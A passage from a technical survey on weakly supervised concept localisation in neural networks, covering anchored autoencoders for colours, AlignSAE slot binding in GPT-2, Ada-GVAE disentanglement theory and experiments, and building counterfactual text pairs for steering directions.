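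If the axis in $D$ is also the anchor for red, the repulsion and anchor terms conflict, because repulsion pushes every colour, including red, off the axis while the anchor pulls red onto it. Fraser and Wielopolski resolve this by changing the weights of the terms during the 1,500 training steps. Repulsion is strong at first and clears the axis. The anchor term becomes dominant at around step 200 and moves red into the cleared space, and the repulsion weight falls to almost zero by step 750.

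The simpler models without repulsion also needed weights that changed during training. The anchor's weight peaked midway and then fell, so that later training could prioritise reconstruction. Fraser and Wielopolski found no fixed weights that worked well in any experiment, and they tuned the schedules by hand while watching the activations. Their visual checks were also a form of supervision, since the two could see whether red was moving toward its intended position.

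### Anchoring red

The inputs in the experiment were colours, each given by the strengths $r$, $g$ and $b$ of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. Each strength took eight values, which makes 512 different colours. Over the whole of training, the network received 96,064 random draws from these colours, so it saw each colour about 188 times. For each draw, a random rule decided whether to attach the label "red", with probability

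$$p_{\text{red}}=0.08\,\Big[r\Big(1-\frac g2-\frac b2\Big)\Big]^8 .$$

Pure red gets the label 8 per cent of the time, an orange with green at half strength 0.8 per cent, and yellow 0.03 per cent. On average, 83 ± 8 draws per model (0.09 per cent) received the label.

That percentage understates the supervision because it counts repeated draws of the same colours. There were only 512 different colours, so 83 labels is a lot. The labels were mildly noisy. By the formula, about one in six falls on pure red and nearly all the others on similar colours, so the labelled examples still centre on a reddish hue. The experiment gives no evidence about labels that are systematically biased towards a proxy.

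The first model had a four-dimensional activation, with red anchored at $(1,0,0,0)$. Fraser and Wielopolski also pulled bright, saturated colours onto the first two axes, using another 108 ± 11 labels. This arranged the hues in a colour wheel and made the plots easier to read. They trained 60 copies from different random starts, and red reached its anchor point in all of them.

They then tried to remove red in two ways. The first, suppression, changes the activation while the network runs and leaves the weights alone:

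$$\hat z'=\hat z-(\hat z\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

If red lies exactly on its anchor, nothing remains after the subtraction. The decoder receives a vector of zeros, which it never met in training, and its output depends only on its internal offsets. Suppose these produce a medium grey, $(0.5,0.5,0.5)$. The error on pure red, $(1,0,0)$, averaged over the three colour strengths, is then

$$\tfrac13\big[(1-0.5)^2+(0-0.5)^2+(0-0.5)^2\big]=\tfrac14 .$$

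The measured error rose from 0.000 to 0.284. For comparison, a decoder that output medium grey for red would have an error of 1/4. Fraser and Wielopolski call this value a theoretical bound, but other outputs would give larger errors, such as 1/3 for black and 1 for cyan. In this model red came out as dark grey. A pure grey with the measured error would have a brightness of 0.08 or 0.58, and only the first of these is dark.

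The second way is to delete the axis permanently by setting to zero the encoder weights that write to it and the decoder weights that read from it. The network then rescales the activation to length 1, which stretches whatever is left. For example, a red stored at $(0.98,0.14,0.14,0)$ becomes $(0,0.14,0.14,0)$ and then $(0,0.71,0.71,0)$, which the decoder reads as some other colour. If that colour is random, with each strength uniform between 0 and 1, then $(1-r)^2$, $g^2$ and $b^2$ each average $\int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13$, and so does the error. Black also gives an error of exactly 1/3, so an error close to 1/3 does not prove that the output is random.

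Deleting the axis raised the error on red by 0.33, but it also raised the error on cyan, the opposite colour, by 0.34. The network had put cyan at the other end of the red axis. The labels determined where red went, but nothing in the training objective discouraged the network from placing other colours on the same axis. Restrictiveness therefore failed for the other colours, because changing from one to another also moved the coordinate assigned to red.

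Suppression left cyan intact because its strength depends on $\max(0,\hat z\cdot\hat v)$. An activation that points away from red therefore keeps its component along the axis. Applying the formula above to every activation would have erased cyan as well.

To reserve the red axis, Fraser and Wielopolski trained another 60 models with repulsion from that axis and from the direction opposite red. The table gives the increase in error after each intervention, including interventions on a model in which only red was anchored. The error for lime, purple, black, grey and white did not change measurably in any row.

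| Model | Intervention | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and bright colours anchored | suppression | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Red and bright colours anchored | deletion of the axis | +0.33 | +0.34 |
| Only red anchored | suppression | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Only red anchored | deletion of the axis | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| Red anchored, with repulsion | suppression | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Red anchored, with repulsion | deletion of the axis | +0.34 | 0.00 |

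With repulsion, deletion removed red and spared cyan. The models with repulsion also had five dimensions instead of four, and two hidden layers instead of one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repulsion terms. The extra dimension probably mattered, because the colours fill a solid cube, which takes three dimensions to represent. In five dimensions, the part of the sphere perpendicular to the red axis is three-dimensional, so the other colours fit. In four dimensions, that part is two-dimensional, like the surface of a ball, and some colours would have to share a point. A language model that stores its concepts in superposition would not have a spare axis to reserve.

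Anchoring also worked for a concept with two dimensions. In a separate model, Fraser and Wielopolski confined bright colours to two axes and then deleted both. Errors rose by between 0.16 and 0.33 for red, lime, cyan and purple, but did not change for black, grey and white.

### How they chose the models to report

The figures for the two main models come from hand-picked runs. Fraser and Wielopolski scored all 60 runs on the selectivity of the intervention, the reconstruction error and how well the activations matched the intended layout. They set aside every run that another run beat overall, which left 4 candidates for suppression and 22 for deletion. From each group they chose the run with the highest selectivity.

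Selectivity is the share of the variance in errors after the intervention that a colour's similarity to red explains ($R^2$). For suppression, the similarity is squared, because suppression removes a component of length $|\hat z\cdot\hat v|$, and a decoder that is roughly linear over short distances turns this into a squared error proportional to $(\hat z\cdot\hat v)^2$. For deletion, the cube was chosen because it fitted better.

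Over all 60 runs, selectivity was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for deletion, while the chosen runs scored 0.99 and 0.98. Suppression therefore works about equally well from any random start, but how well deletion works depends on the start, so anyone relying on deletion would have to test each trained network. The test requires knowing how similar every test colour is to red, which is far more information than the 83 training labels contain.

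### What colours leave untested

A colour is three numbers, and redness is a simple function of them. People agree on which colours are close to red, and a small encoder will tend to give similar colours similar activations, so the activations for unlabelled reds can end up close to those for labelled ones. None of this is true of a concept like deception in text. Fraser and Wielopolski expect that concepts that take up more dimensions or have more complicated shapes may need a larger fraction of labelled examples.

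In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers can also read. Information about a concept could bypass the anchored layer through this route, and it is unknown whether anchoring would prevent that. It is also unknown how many concepts a network can anchor before the competing terms harm its main task. Deletion may also leave traces. With the red axis gone, the activation of a red input could be unusually short before rescaling, which would reveal to an attacker that red had been removed.

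Fraser and Wielopolski propose tests on transformers the size of GPT-2, in which whole passages would be labelled by source or by automatic classifiers. The workshop version (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2026) again reports results only on autoencoders. These results show that a few labels can determine where a network represents a concept when the network has enough capacity and the concept is simple. The method's usefulness for language models is still a conjecture.

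### Binding labels to dictionary entries

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations and used labels to assign certain entries of the autoencoder's dictionary to chosen concepts. They did not try to move the language model's own concepts.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model learned to answer questions about six attributes of each person, which served as the target concepts: date of birth, city of birth, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They then froze the model and recorded its activations at the last token of each question, just before the answer.

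The dictionary had six reserved entries, called slots, and 10,000 free features. The free features formed a residual bank, which held whatever else was needed to rebuild the activation. Without them, each slot would also have had to carry unrelated information.

Training had two stages. During the first 100 passes through the data, the dictionary learned without labels. Another 500 passes then used the loss

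$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SAE}}+\mathcal L_{\text{align}}+0.01\,\mathcal L_{\perp}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{val}} .$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. The alignment loss treats the slot activities $z_1,\dots,z_6$ as scores for the six attributes. If the question asks about attribute $r$, then

$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=-\log\frac{e^{z_r}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}e^{z_j}} ,$$

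which is small only when slot $r$ is much more active than the other slots. $\mathcal L_\perp$ is the sum of the squared covariances between each slot and each free feature. It discourages free features from carrying the concept as well. Like Shao and colleagues' penalty, it does not guarantee restrictiveness, and covariance misses any relation that is not linear.

$\mathcal L_{\text{val}}$ trains a small extra network for each attribute to predict the first token of the answer from the activity of the correct slot. Yang and colleagues added it to make the slots useful for answering. It also complicates what the slots mean, because the activity of the slot for city of birth now has to vary with the city as well as with which attribute the question asks about.

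### Reading and swapping attributes

The result depended heavily on the layer. At layer 6 of 12, the most active slot was the correct one for every test question with familiar wording and for 91.2 per cent of questions with wording kept out of training. At layer 0, the input end, it was correct for 23.8 per cent of questions with familiar wording, not far above the chance rate of 16.7 per cent. Better binding came with a much larger reconstruction error, 0.074 compared with 0.00007.

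Correct reading does not show that the model uses the direction, so Yang and colleagues tried to change its answers. In a swap, they add the dictionary direction $v_j$ of another attribute's slot to the activation $h$:

$$h'=h+\alpha v_j$$

The swap succeeds if the model gives the same person's correct value for attribute $j$. For example, the model answered a question about a date of birth with "24, March, 1964". Adding the university direction with $\alpha=2$ changed the answer to "Wesleyan University".

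At layer 6, 54 per cent of swaps succeeded with $\alpha=1$, 85 per cent with $\alpha=2$ and only 23 per cent with $\alpha=10$. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 94.8 per cent in their abstract but 84.7 per cent in their table of results, and they do not explain the difference. In three quarters of the failures at $\alpha=2$, the model gave the right kind of answer but the wrong item. The same happened in a failure at $\alpha=10$, where they swapped a student's university for her field of study and the model named geography instead of physical therapy. The slots seem to control the type of answer more reliably than which fact the model retrieves.

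Yang and colleagues then removed one loss at a time. Each row below uses the value of $\alpha$ that worked best for it.

| Loss removed | Correct slot, new wording | Successful swaps | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 84.7% | 2 |
| Alignment loss | 16.7% | 5.3% | 0.1 |
| Covariance penalty | 68.9% | 4.6% | 10 |
| Answer prediction | 17.2% | 72.0% | 100 |

Without the covariance penalty, the slots could still identify most attributes, but almost all swaps failed. This would be expected if free features also carry the slot's concept, because adding the slot's direction would then change only part of the signal. Removing answer prediction (last row) reduced the slots' accuracy to chance, even though the alignment loss was still training them to identify the attribute. This result is harder to explain, and Yang and colleagues give no reason for it.

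Skipping the first, unlabelled stage had little effect on binding. The slots were correct on 97.0 per cent of held-out questions, compared with 95.4 per cent for the full procedure. But the free features became much less sparse and strongly correlated with one another, so the first stage matters to a researcher who also wants to interpret the rest of the dictionary.

### When the slot is right but the swap fails

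A second task required the model to combine two facts, as in "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The task used 20 relations and 4,000 training questions, and the dictionary had 100,000 free features. The model output the intermediate person's name and then the final one, and the correct slot was always the most active at each step. But swaps succeeded at most 7.86 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 to 2.7 per cent for a dictionary trained without labels.

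According to Yang and colleagues, the second answer depends on information that the model gathers from many earlier positions in the text, so an edit at one position in one layer cannot redirect it. A linear probe also identified the relation with about 100 per cent accuracy, so the slots had no advantage for reading the concept. But adding slot directions changed answers more often than adding the probe's directions.

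The same task showed that a concept can be readable before the model uses it well. As the language model trained, the slots' accuracy rose early and levelled off, while the model's accuracy on new questions stayed low for longer and then jumped.

Some comparisons with ordinary dictionaries are set up in a way that favours AlignSAE. Yang and colleagues report that each concept occupies about one entry in their dictionary, but hundreds or thousands in one trained without labels. Their formula counts only the reserved slots, so it ignores any trace of the concept in the free features and cannot give a result above 6 when there are six slots. The ordinary dictionary can score in the hundreds only if the count includes all its features. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective produces the one-to-one match between slots and concepts, which may not reflect how the model itself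 organises the concepts.

### The labelling these methods need

AlignSAE uses a label on every training example. Combining 1,000 people, six attributes and two wordings gives up to 12,000 questions, each labelled with its attribute and its answer. These labels cost nothing because a program generated the questions, but labelling natural text on this scale would be expensive.

In a trial with real facts and fewer examples, Yang and colleagues bound 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts about people, places and films, using at most 90 subjects for each relation. The correct slot was the most active for 98.7 per cent of training questions and 75.7 per cent of questions with new wordings or subjects. Two relations with only four and six subjects did noticeably worse. The trial does not show how few examples are enough, because relations differ in difficulty as well as in the number of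 examples.

Ruben Härle and colleagues developed G-SAE at about the same time, and it also uses labelled examples to tie each concept to its own feature. Yang and colleagues take this independent discovery as support for the approach, but they consider their swaps a stronger test than G-SAE's scores, which measure how well a feature isolates a concept.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) have the researcher list the wanted concepts. They studied a dictionary of 65,536 features for the image encoder of CLIP, a model that relates pictures to text. The dictionary was trained on the ImageNet image collection, but they found that it had no feature for 27 to 45 per cent of the concepts on two lists based on ImageNet. They delete the features that are hardest to interpret and least useful for steering, and train new ones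 for the listed concepts that are missing.

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels needed when concepts form a hierarchy. Each training question is labelled with its most specific concept, such as "cow", and with the property it asks about. The method trains a stack of sparse autoencoders, one for each level, and derives the training targets for broader concepts from the level below. For the level that contains "mammal", it adds up the probabilities that the level below assigns to the animals in each class and picks the class with the largest total. With labels for 18 animals, the method placed questions about 24 other animals in the correct class 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 26.0 per cent for features picked from dictionaries trained without labels. The experiments again used a small GPT-2 that had learned the facts beforehand, so they show that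 a hierarchy can replace some labels but not how well the method works on ordinary text.

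## Learning from pairs when nobody records what changed

Pairs are easier to collect when nobody has to record what changed. Two video frames taken a moment apart, for example, usually show the same scene with a few differences. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and colleagues proved that such unannotated pairs can still separate the factors behind the images, provided that each change leaves some factors unchanged. They also developed a training method for these pairs, called Ada-GVAE. Their experiments used small networks and simple images, and are now dated. The theorem does not depend on the network, and neither does its main limit, which is that no number of such pairs can separate a target from a proxy that always changes with it.

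### The theorem and its conditions

Suppose that $d$ independent factors $z=(z_1,\dots,z_d)$ determine an image through a fixed function $g^*$. A program draws the factors of the first image, picks a random set $S$ of factors to keep, and redraws the other $k$ for the second image:

$$x_1=g^*(z),\qquad x_2=g^*(z'),\qquad z'_i=\begin{cases}z_i & \text{if } i\in S\\ \text{a new draw} & \text{if } i\notin S\end{cases}$$

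The researcher sees $x_1$ and $x_2$ but neither the factors nor $S$. For example, in two frames from a film of a robot arm, $S$ might contain every factor except the angle of one joint and the colour of the background.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The factors are independent and continuous, and new draws come from the same distributions as the old ones.
- The function $g^*$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image determines the factors.
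- Every pair has the same number $k$ of redrawn factors, and the researcher knows $k$.
- Two independent draws $S$ and $S'$ of the shared set sometimes have exactly one factor in common, and this can happen for every factor: $P(S\cap S'=\{i\})>0$ for all $i$.

Now take any model of the same form, with its own coordinates $\hat z$, that reproduces the distribution of the pairs exactly. Each of its coordinates depends on one true factor and no other:

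$$\hat z_j=\psi_j\big(z_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ reorders the factors and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function, such as a change of scale. This guarantee requires no record of which factors changed, unlike the guarantees of Shu and colleagues for annotated pairs.

Knowing $k$ lets a researcher rule out rival sets of factors. For example, a change in brightness alone changes both of the twin's coordinates, "large and bright" and "small and bright", so a researcher who knows that only one factor changes in each pair can reject the twin.

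The proof starts with all pairs that have the same shared set. In a model that fits the data, $d-k$ coordinates stay the same within each of these pairs, so they can depend only on the shared factors. The remaining coordinates can depend only on the redrawn factors. The factors within each group may still be mixed, but pairs with a different shared set divide the factors differently. If two shared sets have only one factor in common, only one coordinate stays the same within pairs of both kinds, so it can depend only on that factor.

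If there are three factors (size, brightness and position) and one changes in each pair, the shared set is {size, brightness}, {size, position} or {brightness, position}. The first two sets have only size in common, which isolates size. Likewise, the first and third isolate brightness, and the second and third isolate position.

With more factors, the condition is stricter than necessary. Two shared sets have at least $d-2k$ factors in common. Shapes3D has six factors, so with one change per pair, any two shared sets overlap in at least four, and the condition fails. Yet the method worked best with single changes. The proof suggests this is because a factor that changes alone forms a group by itself, so no second set is needed to isolate it. By the same reasoning, it should be enough if, for any two factors, some pairs change one and keep the other.

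### Factors that always change together

A target and a proxy that always change together do not meet even this weaker requirement. Every shared set contains both or neither, so any two sets that contain the target also both contain the proxy.

Suppose again that size and brightness are Gaussian, and that in every pair either both stay the same or both get new values. The twin's coordinates $u_1$ and $u_2$ stay the same whenever size and brightness do, and otherwise both get new values with the same distribution as the new size and brightness. The two systems therefore produce the same pairs with the same frequencies, so even a million pairs provide no more evidence about the axes than the same number of single pictures.

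Correlation across the data set is less of a problem. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, made object size and viewing angle strongly correlated in Shapes3D and trained Ada-GVAE on pairs in which exactly one factor changed. When the size changed, they drew the new size from those that occur with the given angle, so the change was usually small and both images in the pair still followed the correlation. The models still separated size from angle, often perfectly, whereas unsupervised methods mixed them. The theorem does not cover this result because it assumes independent factors. A researcher checking a set of pairs should therefore check whether the target and the suspected proxy ever change separately. The correlation across the whole data set does not show this.

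How often the target changes without the proxy also matters in practice. The theorem requires only that the probability be above zero, because it assumes unlimited data. If the proxy stays the same in one of every thousand pairs in which the target changes, only about ten of 10,000 such pairs distinguish the two, and training may not pick up such a weak signal.

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, proved a similar limit without assuming that the factors are independent. In their setting, each change adds a fixed but unknown amount to some of the factors, and the encoder learns to represent each change as a fixed shift of its coordinates. In their example, the factors are the horizontal and vertical positions of several balls in a picture. If every push can move a ball horizontally and vertically at once, the encoder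 can learn to separate the balls, but its coordinates for each ball may mix the horizontal and vertical positions. This result requires knowing which pushes act on the same ball.

Pushes that overlap can resolve the mixture. Suppose that some pushes move one ball in both directions, and others move both balls horizontally or both vertically. Let $h_1$ and $v_1$ be the first ball's horizontal and vertical positions, and $h_2$ the second ball's horizontal position. The two kinds of push imply two formulas for the same learned coordinate:

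$$\hat h_1=a_1h_1+a_2v_1+a_3,\qquad \hat h_1=b_1h_1+b_2h_2+b_3$$

Both can hold for all positions only if $a_2=b_2=0$, so the coordinate depends on $h_1$ alone. The intersection rules for annotated pairs work the same way.

In experiments with two to four balls, Ahuja and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.98–0.99 between learned and true positions when each push changed one position. The correlation fell to 0.71–0.87 when each push changed two positions, but rose to 0.86–0.93 when the pushes covered every combination of two positions.

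### How Ada-GVAE works

Ada-GVAE is short for adaptive group variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder describes each coordinate of an image by a Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, instead of a single number. For each pair, Ada-GVAE takes these steps:

1. Encode both images, which gives two Gaussians for every coordinate.
2. For each coordinate $i$, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\delta_i$, a measure of how far the first Gaussian is from the second. If they have the same variance, it is $(\mu_{1,i}-\mu_{2,i})^2/2\sigma_i^2$.
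3. Set the threshold halfway between the largest and the smallest divergence: $\tau=\tfrac12(\max_i\delta_i+\min_i\delta_i)$.
4. Treat each coordinate with $\delta_i<\tau$ as shared, and replace its two Gaussians by a single one with their average mean and average variance. Leave the other coordinates as they are.
5. Draw values from the resulting Gaussians, decode both images, and adjust the networks to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence of the Gaussians from the standard Gaussian.

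Suppose the divergences for a pair are 0.1, 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1. The threshold is $(3.0+0.1)/2=1.55$, so only the third coordinate counts as changed. With equal variances, a divergence of 3.0 puts the two means $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ standard deviations apart. The decoder receives the same Gaussians for both images in coordinates 1, 2 and 4, and different ones in coordinate 3.

Averaging increases reconstruction error when a factor is spread over several coordinates. If the images differ only in brightness and coordinate 1 encodes part of it, averaging replaces that coordinate's two values with one in between, which is wrong for both images. The encoder can lower the error by encoding brightness entirely in coordinate 3.

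The threshold replaces the number $k$, which is usually unknown in practice. Even with a disentangled encoder, it can give the wrong $k$ when two factors change by different amounts, contrary to a remark by Locatello and colleagues that it is always correct for such encoders. Suppose a disentangled encoder gives the divergences 0, 1.2, 3.0 and 0. Two factors have changed, but the threshold is 1.5, so the second coordinate counts as shared and averaging erases its change. With equal variances, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means, so any change smaller than about 71 per cent of the largest one, measured in standard deviations, falls below the threshold. The rule also requires at least one factor to have stayed the same.

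### What the experiments found

Locatello and colleagues used five data sets with known factors. Four contain fairly simple images of shapes, cars, toys and rooms, and the fifth, MPI3D, contains photographs of a robot arm. They trained 6,000 models on pairs, using two adaptive methods and two that require a record of what changed, and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised models. The adaptive models were trained without labels, but a program used the known factors to construct the pairs, so the experiments do not show how often naturally occurring pairs meet the conditions.

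The main measure was DCI disentanglement, which is based on a classifier trained to predict the factors from the coordinates. The score is 100 per cent if each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. The table gives median scores.

| Data set | Best of six unsupervised methods | Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 30.4% | 47.9% |
| SmallNORB | 32.7% | 33.8% |
| Cars3D | 27.8% | 54.0% |
| Shapes3D | 70.9% | 94.6% |
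| MPI3D | 28.7% | 40.1% |

Ada-GVAE came close to full disentanglement only on Shapes3D. On SmallNORB its advantage was tiny, and some other measures favoured an unsupervised method.

The pairs also made it possible to identify good models without labels, which no score in the earlier unsupervised study had done reliably. Locatello and colleagues chose among their models by how well each one rebuilt the pairs after averaging. Models with lower reconstruction error tended to be better disentangled. The chosen models were competitive even with the best unsupervised models, which the researchers picked using the true factors.

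Scores were highest when only one factor changed within a pair, and fell as more factors changed, until the method performed much like an ordinary variational autoencoder. The threshold may partly explain this, since it can miss the smaller of two changes, which isn't a problem when there is only one.

### When the record names only one of several changes

A record of what changed can help, but only if it is complete. Locatello and colleagues tested this with the group variational autoencoder (GVAE), an earlier method that averages every coordinate except those the researcher marks as changed. When exactly one factor changed and was recorded, GVAE generally did better than Ada-GVAE. They then let a random number of factors change but still recorded only one of them. GVAE's performance fell, most of all on the data sets with the most factors. On these pairs, Ada-GVAE, which estimates what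 changed, did better than GVAE did with the incomplete record.

The averaging step suggests how the damage arises. If the factors in coordinates 2 and 3 both changed but the record lists only the one in coordinate 3, the method averages coordinate 2 and loses the difference there. The two images' representations can then differ only in coordinate 3, so the encoder can improve the reconstruction by storing both factors in it. If the listed factor is the target and the unlisted one is a proxy, the incomplete record would lead the encoder to mix the proxy into the target's coordinate.

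Pairs made by editing carry the same risk. Locatello and colleagues suggest combining the two methods when the record is partial, but they did not test this.

### Finding the target's coordinate

Even a perfect result gives the coordinates in an unknown order. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes recovery up to reordering and rescaling as the simplest and most interpretable case. In a weaker case, a method recovers only blocks of factors, such as the positions of one ball, and the factors within a block may remain mixed. In both cases, the researcher still has to find which coordinate or block matches the target concept.

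A few labels may be enough for this step. Suppose one of a model's ten coordinates perfectly separates images with the target from images without it, and a researcher labels six images of each kind. The chance that a coordinate unrelated to the labels also separates them perfectly, in either direction, is $2/\binom{12}{6}=2/924$, or about 0.2 per cent. If all nine other coordinates are unrelated to the labels, the chance that at least one of them does so is at most 2 per cent. But if a proxy appears in all six images with the target and in none of the others, the proxy's coordinate will also separate them perfectly. One pair known to differ only in the target would also identify the right coordinate, because no other coordinate would change.

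Labels can also help to train the representation or choose among trained models. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that imprecise labels on about 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of the data were enough to do both on seven data sets. For a collection of 100,000 images, that is about 10 to 500 labels.

Träuble and colleagues used labels to repair unsupervised models that had mixed two correlated factors. They found the two coordinates involved and fitted a linear regression from them to the true factors. On the more strongly correlated version of Shapes3D, 100 labels lowered the entanglement score of object size and viewing angle from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Uncorrelated factors scored about 0.09. Linear regression can fail when the factors have no natural order, as with colours, or when the mixture involves more than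 two coordinates.

Disentangled representations also made classifiers less sensitive to one kind of biased training set. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers on Ada-GVAE's coordinates while holding another factor constant, as if every training image showed a red object, and then tested them on that factor's other values. Classifiers did better on more disentangled representations, though still generally worse than without the bias. The experiment did not cover the harder case, in which the other factor varies with the target label during training and can act as a proxy for it.

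### Work since 2025

Ada-GVAE assumes that a factor either stays the same or gets a new value. Natural pairs are often less clear-cut. A car approaching a junction may turn left or right, so the same first frame can lead to very different second frames. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi and colleagues, 2026) adds a variable $r$ that represents the difference between two examples, which the network infers from the examples. A penalty limits the information in $r$, because otherwise $r$ could copy the second example. One version of the method also requires $r$ to be sparse. In the paper's image experiments, the method recovered fine details better than the comparison methods, and its representations were more disentangled.

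Other methods rely on an auxiliary variable, an extra measurement that makes the hidden factors independent once its value is known. Earlier theory required this measurement to come from outside the process that generates the data. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries*, Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) allow it to be one of the factors, if that factor is easy to observe. This could help when a suspected proxy is easier to measure than the target, but they tested the method only on synthetic graphs and images.

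Tests on real data are difficult because the true factors are rarely known. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) trained Ada-GVAE on pairs of synthetic images that differed in one factor, then fine-tuned it without labels on real microscopy images. The researchers expected the disentanglement to carry over to the real images, but those had no factor labels, so they could measure it only on the synthetic images, before and after fine-tuning.

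In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) avoided this problem by building a physical system with known factors. Light from red, green and blue lamps passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera, and sensors record the light and the angles of the polarisers. The five factors are the three lamp settings and the two angles. A supervised network recovers all five reliably from the camera images, so the images contain enough information to determine them.

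Gamella and colleagues tested three methods from causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover the causes behind observations. None consistently recovered the factors, even though the researchers varied the factors as each method assumes. The first method compares data collected under different interventions. Its coordinates had an average correlation with the true factors of 0.89 on simulated images but 0.29 on the real images. The researchers attribute the drop to noise, the main difference between the two sets of images.

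The second method is the closest to Ada-GVAE. It combines two kinds of measurement of the same scene and should recover the factors they share. It recovered the lamp colours from the camera and the light sensors, but failed to recover the angles from the camera and the angle sensors. This is surprising, because the angle sensors measure the angles almost directly. The sensor encoder worked, but the image encoder did not pick up the angles. A supervised network with the same architecture did. The method did about as badly on simulated data, so noise alone does not explain the failure.

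The third method, CITRIS, received a record of which factor the experimenters changed at each step, but its coordinates explained only 9 per cent of the variance in their assigned factors on average, and 12 per cent on simulated data.

Gamella and colleagues did not test Ada-GVAE itself, and they could not rule out that other architectures or more data would have helped the second and third methods. They say a method that fails on such a simple system is likely to fail on more complex ones, but caution that success on their system would not have guaranteed success elsewhere.

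## Building counterfactual pairs for language models

A counterfactual pair is a text and an edited copy meant to differ only in the target concept. Researchers who study language models can write these pairs themselves because text is easier to edit than a photograph. If the edit succeeds, the pair is a change pair for the target, and any difference between the two activations comes from the target. Most edits, however, also change something else.

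### Three ways to write the pairs

The easiest way to build counterfactual pairs is to have a program fill a template, such as "The ___ opened the door", once with "surgeon" and once with "nurse". The rest of the sentence stays the same, so any unintended differences come from the inserted words. "Surgeon" and "nurse" differ in length, in how common they are and in the gender that readers associate with them. These differences recur in every pair that uses the two words, so adding more sentences does not average them out.

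Lists of single words have the same problem. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) built a set of gender pairs, such as "hero" and "heroine", and printed 13 of them in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. The feminine word is longer in ten of the pairs, and across all 13 it is 1.7 letters longer on average. Four of the feminine words end in "-ess". A direction computed from these pairs could partly encode word length or that ending. Word lists can also contain mistakes. The paper's examples of pairs meant to differ only in language include "headmaster" and "headmistress", which are both English and differ in gender.

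People can instead edit natural texts by hand, which gives more varied sentences. But an editor making a hundred requests polite may add "please" to most of them, so "please" becomes a proxy for politeness. Adding words is also easier than removing them, so the edited copies may be longer. It helps to start half of the edits from polite texts and make those rude.

A language model can produce thousands of rewrites cheaply, but when asked for one change, it may also alter vocabulary, tone and sentence length throughout the text. If people wrote all the originals and a model wrote all the copies, the two texts in each pair also differ in who wrote them. Having the model write both texts removes that difference, but not the unrequested changes.

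### The mean difference and its blind spot

The simplest way to use the pairs is to average the differences between their activations:

$$d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(\tilde x_i)-f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the activation for the original text and $f(\tilde x_i)$ the activation for the edited copy. A researcher can read the concept by measuring how far an activation extends along $d$, or steer the model by adding a multiple of $d$ to its activations. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier work that used contrasting prompts to find directions for truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

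Averaging removes differences that point one way in some pairs and the opposite way in others. It keeps every difference that recurs in the same direction, whether or not the researcher intended it. Suppose the target shifts activations along a direction $t$ and a proxy shifts them along $q$, where both have length 1 and are perpendicular. If every pair changes both, then $d=t+q$, and its cosine with the target is $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. If every pair changes the target but only a third also change the proxy, then $d=t+\tfrac13q$ and

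$$\cos(d,t)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(1/3)^2}}\approx0.95 .$$

Even at a cosine of 0.95, steering with this $d$ moves the proxy a third as much as the target. If the proxy also shifts three times as much as the target in the pairs where it changes, the cosine falls back to 0.71. Adding more pairs of the same kind does not reduce this error. It disappears only if the proxy's changes cancel, for example if a third of the pairs lengthen the text and another third shorten it by the same amount.

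### Modelling each difference separately

The mean difference discards the information about which pairs changed the proxy. The sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues keeps this information by modelling each pair's difference as a sum of a few concept shifts. Each pair may differ in several concepts, and nobody has to record which ones. In their example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three of five concepts.

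The method assumes that activations depend linearly on concepts, $z=Ac$, where $c$ lists the strength of every concept and each column of $A$ is one concept's direction. If the model stores its concepts in superposition, nobody can recover all of $c$ from $z$. Taking differences makes the problem smaller, because concepts that stay the same within every pair cancel out:

$$\delta^z=f(\tilde x)-f(x)=A_V\,\delta^c_V$$

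$V$ is the set of concepts that change in at least some of the pairs, $\delta^c_V$ lists their shifts in one pair, and $A_V$ contains only their directions.

An encoder $r$ estimates the shifts from the difference, and a decoder $q$ rebuilds the difference from them. Both are linear apart from constant offsets. Training solves

$$\min_{r,q}\ \mathbb E\,\big\|\delta^z-q(r(\delta^z))\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\,\big\|r(\delta^z)\big\|_0\le\beta ,$$

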